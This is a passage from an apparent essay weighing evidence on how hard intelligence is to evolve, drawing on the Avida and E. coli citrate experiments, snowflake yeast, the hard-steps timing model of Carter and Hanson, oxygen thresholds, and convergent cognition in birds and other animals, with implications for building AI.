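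Digital organisms allow a more direct test, since they do mutate and compete. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a system called Avida, in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could only copy themselves. A program ran faster if it evolved the ability to perform any of nine logic functions, and harder functions earned larger rewards. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

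EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler functions, and EQU never evolved, although about 75 percent more genotypes arose in these populations. No single simpler function was essential, since EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 different combinations.

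| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46 percent) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 (34 percent) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The rewards for simpler functions made a very large difference, but the experiment doesn't show that EQU was impossible without them, because zero successes in 50 runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. Even with all those rewards in place, more than half of the populations failed to evolve EQU within the time limit.

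The researchers also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, and of those 111 steps, 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The 110th more than halved the program's fitness by destroying a simpler function. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost EQU. The lineage had therefore crossed a fitness valley, though a narrow one, because the very next step produced EQU.

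Of the finished program's 60 instructions, 35 were essential to EQU, and removing any one of them destroyed the function completely. All but one of the 35 were in place before the program could perform EQU, and 22 were also needed for simpler functions. Someone who saw only the finished program might well conclude that it arose in a leap.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions, and answer that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their answer is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not show how often nature provides useful intermediate steps, which the hardness premise depends on.

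### The citrate experiment and the dispute about it

In one experiment with bacteria, nobody designed the intermediate steps. In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. The researchers move each population to fresh medium every day and regularly freeze samples they can revive later. The medium contains a little glucose for food and much more citrate, which is there for chemical reasons. *E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, partly because it doesn't switch on the gene for the protein that brings citrate into the cell.

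After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of 12 *E. coli* populations began to use citrate, at first extremely weakly. By 33,000 generations, they used it well enough that the population grew several times larger. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that none of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability after 30 years.

To test whether citrate use came from a single rare mutation that could have happened at any time, the researchers revived frozen bacteria and let them evolve again. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) summarises these replays, which the laboratory first reported in 2008. The replays started from 270 clones taken from different points in the population's history. Citrate use evolved 17 times, from 13 of the clones,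 all of which dated from generation 20,000 or later. It never evolved from the original ancestor, whose mutation rate to citrate use was below about 4 in 10 trillion per cell per generation. Something in the first 20,000 generations had therefore made the later change more likely.

Blount and colleagues divide the process into three stages. In the first, potentiation, earlier mutations made the new ability easier to evolve. In the second, actualization, the cell accidentally duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of the transporter gene beside a genetic switch that works in the presence of oxygen. Both the transporter and the switch already existed. In the third, refinement, further mutations strengthened the ability, at first mainly by adding more copies of the rearranged segment.

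Later work partly explains the first stage. The population had adapted early to feeding on acetate, a waste product the bacteria release. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, this seems to have changed their metabolism so that a mutation giving access to citrate, which would have reduced fitness in the ancestor, slightly increased it in the descendants. Another reason the weak early citrate users survived is that strongly beneficial mutations had become rarer by then, so fewer competitors were improving quickly.

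In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), working in a different laboratory, challenged the idea that citrate use rarely evolves. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or with a little glucose or glycerol added, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and the refinements came within 100. The genetic changes were the same kind as in Lenski's population, and bacteria without the transporter gene never acquired the ability. They concluded that the long wait in Lenski's experiment was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

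Their main explanation is the difference between a selection, in which only the desired mutant can grow, and a screen, in which its parents can grow too. In Lenski's experiment, ordinary bacteria could live on the glucose, and citrate users had to compete with them. The timing of the transfers probably mattered as well. When Blount and colleagues engineered a bacterium with only the first, weak form of the trait, it didn't begin to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out. Lenski's laboratory moved the bacteria to fresh medium every 24 hours, so a mutant like this had almost no chance to benefit. Van Hofwegen and colleagues left their cultures for a week or longer.

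Differences between strains account for part of the speed. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, published in 2025, points out that efficient citrate use needs a second transporter. Strain B, which Lenski used, needs a mutation to activate that transporter, but strain K-12 does not. Most of the 46 mutants came from K-12 and so needed one fewer mutation. But ten came from strain B, and six of those evolved from the exact ancestor of Lenski's populations after 63 days.

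Van Hofwegen and colleagues are right that citrate use is not inherently rare, but they go too far when they write that Lenski's experiments "negate" the idea that evolution would turn out differently if replayed. The replays began from bacteria with different histories and kept them under similar conditions, and the later bacteria were clearly better at evolving the trait. As *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* describes, two mutations are enough to give a reconstructed strain full use of citrate, yet Lenski's population apparently could not evolve the trait this way until other mutations had occurred.

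Van Hofwegen and colleagues also object that no new gene function evolved. This is true of the transporter, but complex traits usually evolve by reusing existing genes, so the objection gives little reason to discount the result.

The same trait therefore required a very unlikely leap in one setting and only a few small steps in another. The settings differed in whether the weak early form brought a benefit and in which mutations the bacteria already had. The ability evolved within a few weeks in the other experiment, but a biologist who knew only Lenski's 12 populations, where it arose late and in a single lineage, might reasonably have taken it for a fluke.

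### Snowflake yeast and the first step to large bodies

Yeast cells normally separate after dividing. If a mutation disables a gene called ACE2, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers and form branching clusters known as snowflakes, which grow until they break under mechanical strain. In the classic experiments, researchers let a culture stand and select the cells that sink fastest, which favours clusters because they are heavier. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) reports that almost all the snowflakes from a selection experiment with the yeast *K. lactis* had a damaged ACE2 gene. Snowflakes of baker's yeast, a different species, can also have a damaged ACE2 gene.

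Forming clusters is an easy step for evolution because it only requires disabling a gene. Many different mutations can do that, while citrate use required a particular kind of rearrangement. Clusters may not even need to be useful in themselves to spread. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* (2026) describes mixed cultures of single-celled and snowflake yeast that differed only in ACE2. When both also lacked CLN3, a gene that helps to control cell division, the snowflakes outcompeted the single cells, although the researchers only let the cultures grow and diluted them every two days. Multicellularity may thus have spread as a side effect of changes in the timing of cell division.

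*Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) shows that snowflake yeast can grow large without anything like blood vessels, which biologists have assumed large organisms need. Food reaches the inside of a cluster by diffusion, which becomes less effective as the cluster grows. But once a cluster is big enough, its metabolism changes the density of the surrounding liquid, and this creates currents that carry in nutrients. This physical effect lets clusters keep growing exponentially until they are visible to the naked eye.

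Cells in a complex body also have to specialise. Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection*, found that genetically identical multicellular yeast can switch at random between two forms. Specialisation might evolve from differences like these, though two interchangeable forms are far simpler than tissues.

Clustering also creates new problems. In the *K. lactis* experiment, a single-celled lineage evolved that attaches to snowflake clusters and sinks with them, while still growing faster than they do. Larger bodies need some protection against such cheats. The yeast results are therefore evidence mainly about the first step towards an animal with a nervous system, and much less about the later ones.

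### Why brains are a harder case

Biologists can use physics to measure how good each intermediate form of the eye is, but nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence. To calculate whether selection would favour a slightly better memory or rudimentary language, a biologist would need to know how many additional offspring it brought, after allowing for its disadvantages. The researchers set these rewards themselves in Avida, but they are the main thing we don't know for the ancestors of humans.

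The tasks also differ greatly from general intelligence, which has no fixed target like computing EQU or using citrate as food. General intelligence depends on learning during an individual's lifetime, which none of these organisms does in any comparable way. A mutation that affects the brain acts through the growth of a whole body, where it may have many side effects. The experiments can't show whether selection for solving particular problems tends to produce an ability to solve new ones.

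We also can't apply the waiting times for microbes directly to large animals. Lenski's bacteria went through 31,000 generations in about 15 years, but the same number of generations would take 620,000 years in an animal with a 20-year generation. Large animals have much smaller populations, and they reproduce sexually. Sex can bring together useful mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also break up a combination that works only as a whole. The formulas above assume asexual reproduction, so they leave out both effects.

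Laboratory evidence is also biased towards easy steps, because an experiment can capture a change that takes a few weeks or years but not one that takes a billion years. If a trait evolves readily in the laboratory, that is good evidence that it is easy to evolve under those conditions. If it doesn't appear, it could be slightly too slow for the experiment or too improbable for almost any planet, and only a record much longer than any experiment could help to distinguish these possibilities.

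## What the timing and uniqueness of major steps show

The history of life on Earth is the only record of evolution long enough to include changes that take a billion years. Despite the selection effect, the dates of the major changes and whether each happened once or repeatedly are clues to how many hard steps our ancestry contains. A hard step is a necessary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable window, the period when the planet can support the relevant kind of life. An easy step is a necessary change that should happen well within that window.

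### Carter's comparison of three times

In 1983, Brandon Carter compared three lengths of time: how long evolution should be expected to take to produce observers, which nobody knows; how long it took on Earth; and how long Earth stays habitable. Evolution took about 4.5 billion years, and Carter put the habitable window at about 10 billion years, the stable lifetime of the Sun. Mills and colleagues explain that Carter found it a strange coincidence that evolution took about half the window. The burning of a star and the evolution of animals have no obvious connection, so their timescales could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million.

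Carter reasoned that if the expected time were much shorter than the window, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. For example, if observers had a constant chance of appearing and took 100 million years on average, the chance of their taking at least 4.5 billion years would be e^-45, or about 3 in 100 billion billion. If the expected time were about equal to the window, the durations of two unrelated processes would have to match by luck, which Carter would accept only on specific evidence. If the expected time were much longer, most planets would never produce observers, but the few that did would have to do so before the window closed, usually after much of it had passed. This fits our own case, so Carter concluded that observers are rare.

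The argument follows the self-sampling assumption (SSA) in treating us as a random sample from the planets where observers evolved. Its most doubtful assumption is that observers could have evolved at any time in Earth's history. Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay, and much of the later dispute is about whether geology provides one.

### Why hard steps tend to be evenly spaced

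Suppose a hard step has a constant chance of happening each year and an expected wait of τ years. Over a much shorter time t, the chance that it happens is about t/τ. If a second hard step can happen only after the first, both have to fit into the same period, and adding up all the ways they can do so gives t²/(2τ₁τ₂). For n steps in a fixed order, the chance of finishing by time t is about

tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

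The expected waits affect only the constant that multiplies tⁿ, and this constant cancels out among planets that succeed. Of the planets that complete all n steps within a window of length T, a fraction (t/T)ⁿ have done so by time t. The dates of the steps are distributed like n points placed at random on a line and numbered in order. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) gives the average date of step r as T × r/(n + 1). With five hard steps and a window of 6 billion years, the steps happen on average after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion years, leaving a billion years at the end. These averages are the same whether a step's expected wait is a hundred billion years or 10^1000 years.

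Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates this with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and these are the average times in the successful ones:

| Lock | Expected time with no deadline | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
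| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

On average, about 14 minutes are also left over. Someone who saw only the successful attempts could pick out the two easy locks, but could not tell that the fifth was ten times as hard as the fourth. Similarly, a billion-year gap in the fossil record can show that a step was not quick, but not how hard it was. The spacing is even only on average. Hanson calculates that the standard deviation of each gap is at least 76 percent of its mean, so a single successful planet may have very uneven gaps.

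### How many hard steps the dates allow

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use an estimate that complex life has about 1.1 billion years left before the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable for it. If 4.5 billion years have passed, the window is 5.6 billion years long, and a planet that succeeds has a chance of (4.5/5.6)ⁿ of finishing at least as early as Earth did:

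| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing this early or earlier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent |
| 2 | 65 percent |
| 5 | 34 percent |
| 7 | 22 percent |
| 20 | 1.3 percent |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion |

With 100 hard steps, a successful planet would typically have only about 55 million years left. Earth has far more, so our ancestry almost certainly did not include that many. The limit on the number of steps depends on how long complex life can last. If it has 1.9 billion years left, the upper end of the range that Mills and colleagues cite, the chance that a planet with seven hard steps would have at least as much time left as Earth falls from 22 to about 8.5 percent.

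Shulman and Bostrom draw the lesson for AI that human intelligence did not depend on hundreds of separate hard steps in brain design. That rules out one especially discouraging version of Hard Intelligence, but others remain. A single step that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000 would be enough to make Hard Intelligence true, and the dates are entirely compatible with such a step.

The dates also cannot show whether evolution followed a long gradual path with permanent dead ends, such as the earlier example of 22,000 small improvements. Hanson and colleagues call a change that either succeeds at once or fails for good a "try-once" step. Such steps make success less likely but take no time, so a successful planet's history looks the same with or without them.

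The formula also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step happened on the human branch, which separated from the chimpanzee branch about 6 million years ago. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was recent. The other four then fall at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years, and the chance that at least one of them falls within the last 6 million is 1 − (1 − 0.006/4.5)⁴, or about 0.5 percent. This calculation doesn't rule out a single hard step on the human branch. Observers should appear soon after the last hard step, so it would not be surprising if that step was recent.

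However, this allowance for one step depends on when the wait for it began, which is when a lineage capable of taking it first existed. If many kinds of animal could have taken the last step, the wait may have been hundreds of millions of years. But if only great apes could have, it began roughly 25 million years ago. If apes then had another 1.1 billion years in which to take the step, the chance that they would take it in the first 25 million, given that they took it at some point, would be only about 2 percent.

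The stretch since the first animals matters more for AI because it includes the whole evolution of nervous systems. If this stretch lasted 600 million years and the last of five hard steps was recent, it has a 44 percent chance of also containing at least one of the other four, and a 9 percent chance of containing two or more of them.

These figures assume that a completed step is permanent. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models catastrophes that can undo a step. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps on successful planets cluster closer to the present. Several recent hard steps would then be less surprising than the simple formula implies.

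### Estimates of the number and difficulty of hard steps

Carter first put the number of hard steps at one or two, because the Sun was expected to stay stable for another 5 billion years. By 2007, climate models had reduced the estimate of the time remaining to about 1 billion years. That meant about five sixths of a 6-billion-year window had passed, and Carter raised the number of steps to between four and eight. Five steps fit the fossil record best if all our evolution took place on Earth, or six if life began on Mars. The six steps were the origin of life, cyanobacteria, eukaryotic cells, sex, large animals and humans.

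The steps fit even spacing partly because of how Carter chose them. Geologists divide Earth's history into four eons, two of them about twice as long as the others. Carter gave the long eons two hard steps each because the model predicts intervals of similar length, so the resulting even spacing isn't independent evidence for the model.

Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps from two intervals, using a window of 5.4 billion years. With n hard steps, each interval should average 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion years remaining in the window imply 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12.5 steps, or anything from 5.7 to 26 given the uncertainty about that date. They settled on a middle value of six and a plausible range of 3 to 12. The higher estimate holds only if the origin of life was a hard step, because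 the timing of an easy step doesn't indicate how many hard ones there were.

They also point out that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A tumour usually needs six or seven mutations in one cell, each unlikely within a lifetime, and the risk of cancer rises with age roughly as the formula predicts. This agreement supports the mathematics more than its use for evolution, because cancer researchers can compare many patients with people who stayed healthy, while Earth is a single case.

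Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each should take. Their fullest model has four steps: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sex, and human intelligence. They allowed the expected wait for each to lie anywhere between 10^-14 and 10^10 billion years, with equal probability for every factor of ten. These assumptions alone gave an 18 percent probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1 percent chance of completing all four steps in time. After they accounted for the dates and the selection effect, this probability fell to 0.03 percent.

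The dates are strong evidence against short waits, because a step expected within 10 million years should not take a billion. But they can't distinguish a wait of 100 billion years from one of 10^10 billion, because both lead to the same dates on planets where intelligence evolves. The estimate of how rare intelligence is therefore depends largely on the longest wait the researchers allowed. In a three-step model, they would have to rule out waits longer than about 40 billion years to get even a 10 percent probability that intelligence evolves on more than a tenth of Earth-like planets. They consider that limit unreasonably low, because a change that requires one exact combination of many parts could take vastly longer. But the Avida and citrate experiments showed that the wait for a complex trait can be far shorter if some of the parts are useful by themselves.

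Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a late rise in oxygen would change their result. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared about 340 million years ago. Short waits became much more plausible, because a late start removes the evidence against them. But a late start provides no evidence against long waits, and more than 60 percent of the probability remained on waits so long that fewer than one planet in a trillion would succeed.

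### Oxygen and the opening of habitable windows

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their model, each major change became possible when Earth's environment passed some threshold, and then happened fairly readily. Humans arrived late, on this account, because the planet took more than 4 billion years to become suitable for them.

Their main example is oxygen. The early atmosphere had almost none. By about 2.2 billion years ago, when up to 52 percent of Earth's history had passed, the level had settled above trace amounts. It stabilised near today's level only about 420 to 400 million years ago, when 91 percent had passed. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, so the air has reliably suited humans for only about the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Open fires, which industry has depended on, need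 about 88 percent of today's level.

| Step | Condition | When Earth met it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Liquid water and an end to sterilising impacts | Between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Possibly seas cooler than about 70°C | Disputed |
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4 percent of today's oxygen | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of today's oxygen | After oxygen first rose, but the date is disputed |
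| Humans | 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen | About 0.4 billion years ago |

The case for humans is much firmer than the case for animals. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. But in an experiment with snowflake yeast, clusters grew much larger with no oxygen, and also at 72 percent of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27 percent. Low oxygen may therefore have kept early multicellular life small. Mills and colleagues caution that the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had whip-like flagella, which could have driven oxygen-rich water through a colony.

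A threshold explains why a change did not happen earlier, but not why it happened at all. Too little oxygen accounts for the first 4.1 billion years of the wait for humans, which leaves about 400 million to explain. We can apply the hard-steps formula to this shorter period. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, we arrived 27 percent of the way through it. The chance of arriving this early is 27 percent with one hard step in the window, 7 percent with two, and 2 percent with three. Late oxygen therefore greatly weakens the case that there must have been hard steps, but it is still compatible with one between early land animals and humans. In a similar calculation in 2007, Carter found that counting only the oxygen-rich period brought the estimate back down to one or two hard steps, although he preferred to regard the rise of oxygen as a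 result of the hard steps themselves.

The model also depends on the environmental changes being likely. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, the gas was bound to build up in the air, whether that took about 100,000 years or hundreds of millions. In some computer models, the later rises happen without any special trigger. But a planet with a different mass, composition or orbit might absorb oxygen as fast as life released it, and nobody knows how typical Earth is. If most planets with life never build up enough oxygen, intelligent life would be rare for geological reasons that don't affect building AI.

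### Unique events that may not have been improbable

Biologists call an innovation known to have arisen only once an evolutionary singularity, and they often take its uniqueness as a sign that it was improbable. The five most common candidates for hard steps in the literature that Mills and colleagues survey are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans. Each corresponds to a single surviving branch of the tree of life. Mills and colleagues offer three ways this pattern could arise even if the steps were not improbable.

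One is lost evidence. An innovation may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no recognisable trace. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared supposed singularities with innovations known to have evolved repeatedly. The singularities were significantly more likely to date from the Precambrian, more than 540 million years ago, when the record is poorest. Vermeij also looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use to hunt. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 percent contained five species or fewer. Groups this small can easily vanish, and most of them probably would over a billion years.

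The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how a step that happened more than once could look unique. The ancestors of algae and plants gained photosynthesis by taking in a cyanobacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they realised that *Paulinella* had taken in a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. There are three known photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the *Paulinella* branch had lived and died out in the Precambrian, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that it had happened twice.

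Vermeij's data make lost origins plausible but don't show that they occurred. The same pattern would appear if some early innovations really were harder, or if the first organisms to have them spread so widely that nothing similar could evolve later. *Paulinella* is better evidence because it is an actual second case. It removes one event from the list of singularities, though that event is not one of the five main candidates.

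Another explanation is a priority effect, in which the first lineage to gain an innovation fills the niche and keeps later ones out. Bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, using different kinds of pigment. According to an analysis that Mills and colleagues cite, one system makes better use of scarce light and the other makes better use of the cell's protein, so neither could take over the whole niche, but each could suppress newcomers that used its own method. Early cyanobacteria may also have outcompeted other potential oxygen producers whose chemistry did not yet work well. But priority effects do not always prevent a second origin, since *Paulinella* gained photosynthesis in a world already full of algae. The biologists Booth and Doolittle called the idea that the lineage of today's eukaryotes outcompeted its near relatives "ecologically naive", although they accepted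 that such relatives may have existed and died out.

Finally, an innovation may destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder". Life probably began in an environment without oxygen. Later organisms added oxygen to the air, so life could no longer start in the same way, though existing life could continue.

The case for calling the origin of animals a singularity is weaker, because at least four other groups of eukaryotes, including land plants and some fungi, have also evolved complex bodies. Animals are unusual mainly because their cells can swallow other cells, which cell walls prevent in plants and fungi. Whether this makes the origin of animals unique depends on how narrowly one describes the event, and almost any event is unique if described narrowly enough.

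### Whether humans shut out their rivals

Mills and colleagues apply the same reasoning to our own species. Human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, or among primates more generally, before humans took over the niche and drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals are the obvious example, though researchers still debate whether modern humans caused their disappearance. Mills and colleagues add that other animals also use tools, solve problems, learn socially and communicate, and that anthropologists struggle to name one uniquely human trait that explains our technology.

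If Neanderthals and modern humans evolved human-like abilities separately, that would not be strong evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. They were close relatives and inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. Separate origins would show that the last steps were easy for an animal that already had most of the necessary biology, but not how hard it was for that animal to evolve in the first place.

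Competition from humans also can't explain why no other lineage evolved general intelligence first. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, while the air has been suitable for human-like animals for about 400 million years. Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilisation in the distant past might have left no evidence we could distinguish from natural processes. There is no sign of one, but the possibility is a reason for caution about the claim that humans were first.

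The uniqueness of human intelligence is weak evidence. Suppose the world's animals produced a species as intelligent as ours about once every 50 million years. The chance of a second one evolving within 300,000 years of the first would be only 0.6 percent, even if humans did nothing to prevent it. Unless such species evolve very often, the first to ask whether it is unique will nearly always be the only one at the time. The length of time before humans evolved is more informative than the absence of a second such species since.

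### What the critics concede and how Hanson replied

Mills and colleagues present a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but do not claim to have refuted it. They describe their other explanations of uniqueness as "poorly explored". They also accept that the five main candidates are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years.

Robin Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025). He grants that each known step might have been delayed only until the environment was right, because "we just don't know enough to say otherwise". But he objects that this view doesn't explain why the gaps between the major steps are similar to one another and to the time that remains, which he calls a "remarkable coincidence" if there were no hard steps. It also leaves the Great Filter unexplained, the barrier that would explain why we see no signs of alien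 civilizations.

The argument from even gaps is weak. The hard-steps model predicts that gaps will be equal on average but vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least 76 percent of the mean. Mills and colleagues calculate a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, about 25 to 50 percent of the mean. The gaps are more even than the model predicts, but four gaps are too few to be strong evidence for or against the model.

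The coincidence with the remaining time is better evidence, but still modest. If there are no hard steps and observers appear after a fixed delay, equally likely to be any length up to 5.6 billion years, the chance that the delay is at least 4.5 billion years is about 20 percent. With five hard steps, the chance of arriving that late is about 66 percent, so our late arrival favours hard steps by a factor of about three. If shorter delays are more likely, with equal probability for each tenfold range from 100 million years upwards, the factor rises to about 12. Good geological reasons to expect a long delay could outweigh either factor.

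Our failure to detect other civilisations is a problem for Mills and colleagues only if advanced civilisations usually become detectable from far away. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that Earth would have received a signal in the roughly 65 years that people have been able to detect one. If other habitable planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to reach our stage, the median chance across the scenarios was under 6 percent. We should therefore expect to have received no signal even if Earth's history is typical. However, they assume that signals fade with distance and can be detected only within a limited radius. Their model doesn't include the civilisations that Hanson's argument concerns, which expand across galaxies and visibly change them. Mills and colleagues could still answer that the Great Filter comes after intelligence.

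Other recent work also takes the criticism seriously. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* notes that it has reduced the impact of the 2021 model by Hanson and colleagues, which relies on hard steps to predict when expanding civilisations appear. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses the alternative without hard steps, but it mainly proposes two thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. These are close to Carter's original candidates, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.

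### What other planets could show

Observations of planets around other stars would largely avoid the selection effect, because those planets did not have to produce us. Astronomers are beginning to measure the gases in their atmospheres, and Mills and colleagues set out what different hypotheses predict for rocky, Earth-like planets:

| Hypothesis | Expected atmospheres |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is a hard step | Signs of life are rare |
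| Life is easy, but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard | Many planets have life without oxygen, and few have oxygen-rich air |
| There are no hard steps | Young planets resemble the early Earth, and older ones have more oxygen |

If there are no hard steps before technological civilisation, signs of technology should also be common on planets that are old enough. This prediction is less certain than the one about oxygen, because a civilisation might not last long or might leave nothing that a telescope could detect.

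Snyder-Beattie and colleagues propose another test using red dwarfs, small stars that typically last about a trillion years. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable for life as Earth, the extra time would make them between 10,000 and 10 billion times as likely to complete all the steps. Almost all observers should then live around red dwarfs. Since we don't, the researchers predict that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. Finding that they are as suitable as Earth would be strong evidence against the simple hard-steps model. The model of Hanson and colleagues might still explain why we don't orbit a red dwarf. In it, expanding civilisations eventually fill the universe and prevent new ones from evolving, so observers have to appear early, before most red dwarfs have had time to produce any.

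Even a large survey of atmospheres would not answer the most important question for AI. Abundant oxygen on other planets would show that photosynthesis and the build-up of oxygen are not hard steps, but not whether those planets had animals with nervous systems or how often such animals become intelligent.

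## Intelligence that evolved more than once

We can't yet observe how often animals on other planets become clever, but several lineages on Earth did so separately from ours. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution. This evidence largely escapes the selection effect because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the existence of observers doesn't guarantee clever animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree. Humans could exist even if crows and octopuses were no more capable than earthworms.

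| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Reported abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows, ravens and parrots | 300 to 320 million years ago | Toolmaking, hiding food from thieves, waiting for a better reward |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in mirrors |
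| Whales and dolphins | Roughly as for elephants | Complex brains and advanced cognition, but perhaps no limbs suited to tools |

The octopus is the most distant of these relatives. The ancestor it shares with us was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants compare well with great apes on several measures. Their success with mirrors is weaker evidence than it once seemed, because some fish also use their reflections to guide their behaviour, as Barton and Barrett note in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025).

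Field reports show a similar pattern. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews counts of innovations, which are new behaviours observed in wild animals. In 1921, for example, blue tits near Southampton began opening milk bottles on doorsteps to drink the cream. The bird records contain more than 2,300 cases. When the counts are corrected for how much researchers study each group, the genus of crows and ravens is more than eight standard deviations above the bird average. High innovation rates also seem to have evolved three or four times in primates, including once in the capuchin monkeys of the Americas, whose lineage split from that of the great apes more than 40 million years ago.

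### Tests of self-control and problem-solving

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks that require an animal to hold back an obvious but useless response. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes the designs. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at an open end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal passes if it still goes to the end, and fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, A, and then watches the experimenter move it to another, B. The animal fails if it searches at A again.

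Great apes did best, and absolute brain size predicted success better than anything else the researchers measured. But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds, none of them crows or ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, with ten trials for each bird:

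| Species | Successful trials | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 percent | 368 |
| Raven | 100 percent | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99 percent | 377 |
| Jackdaw | 97 percent | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95 percent | 341 |
| Gorilla | 94 percent | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 percent | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 percent | 89 |

Even great tits, which have about 3 percent of a raven's brain volume, averaged 80 percent on a self-control test in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018).

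However, the cylinder task tests only whether an animal can stop itself from reaching, which is much simpler than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Experience with transparent materials also matters. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning what a transparent wall was. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had been familiar with such surfaces since they were young.

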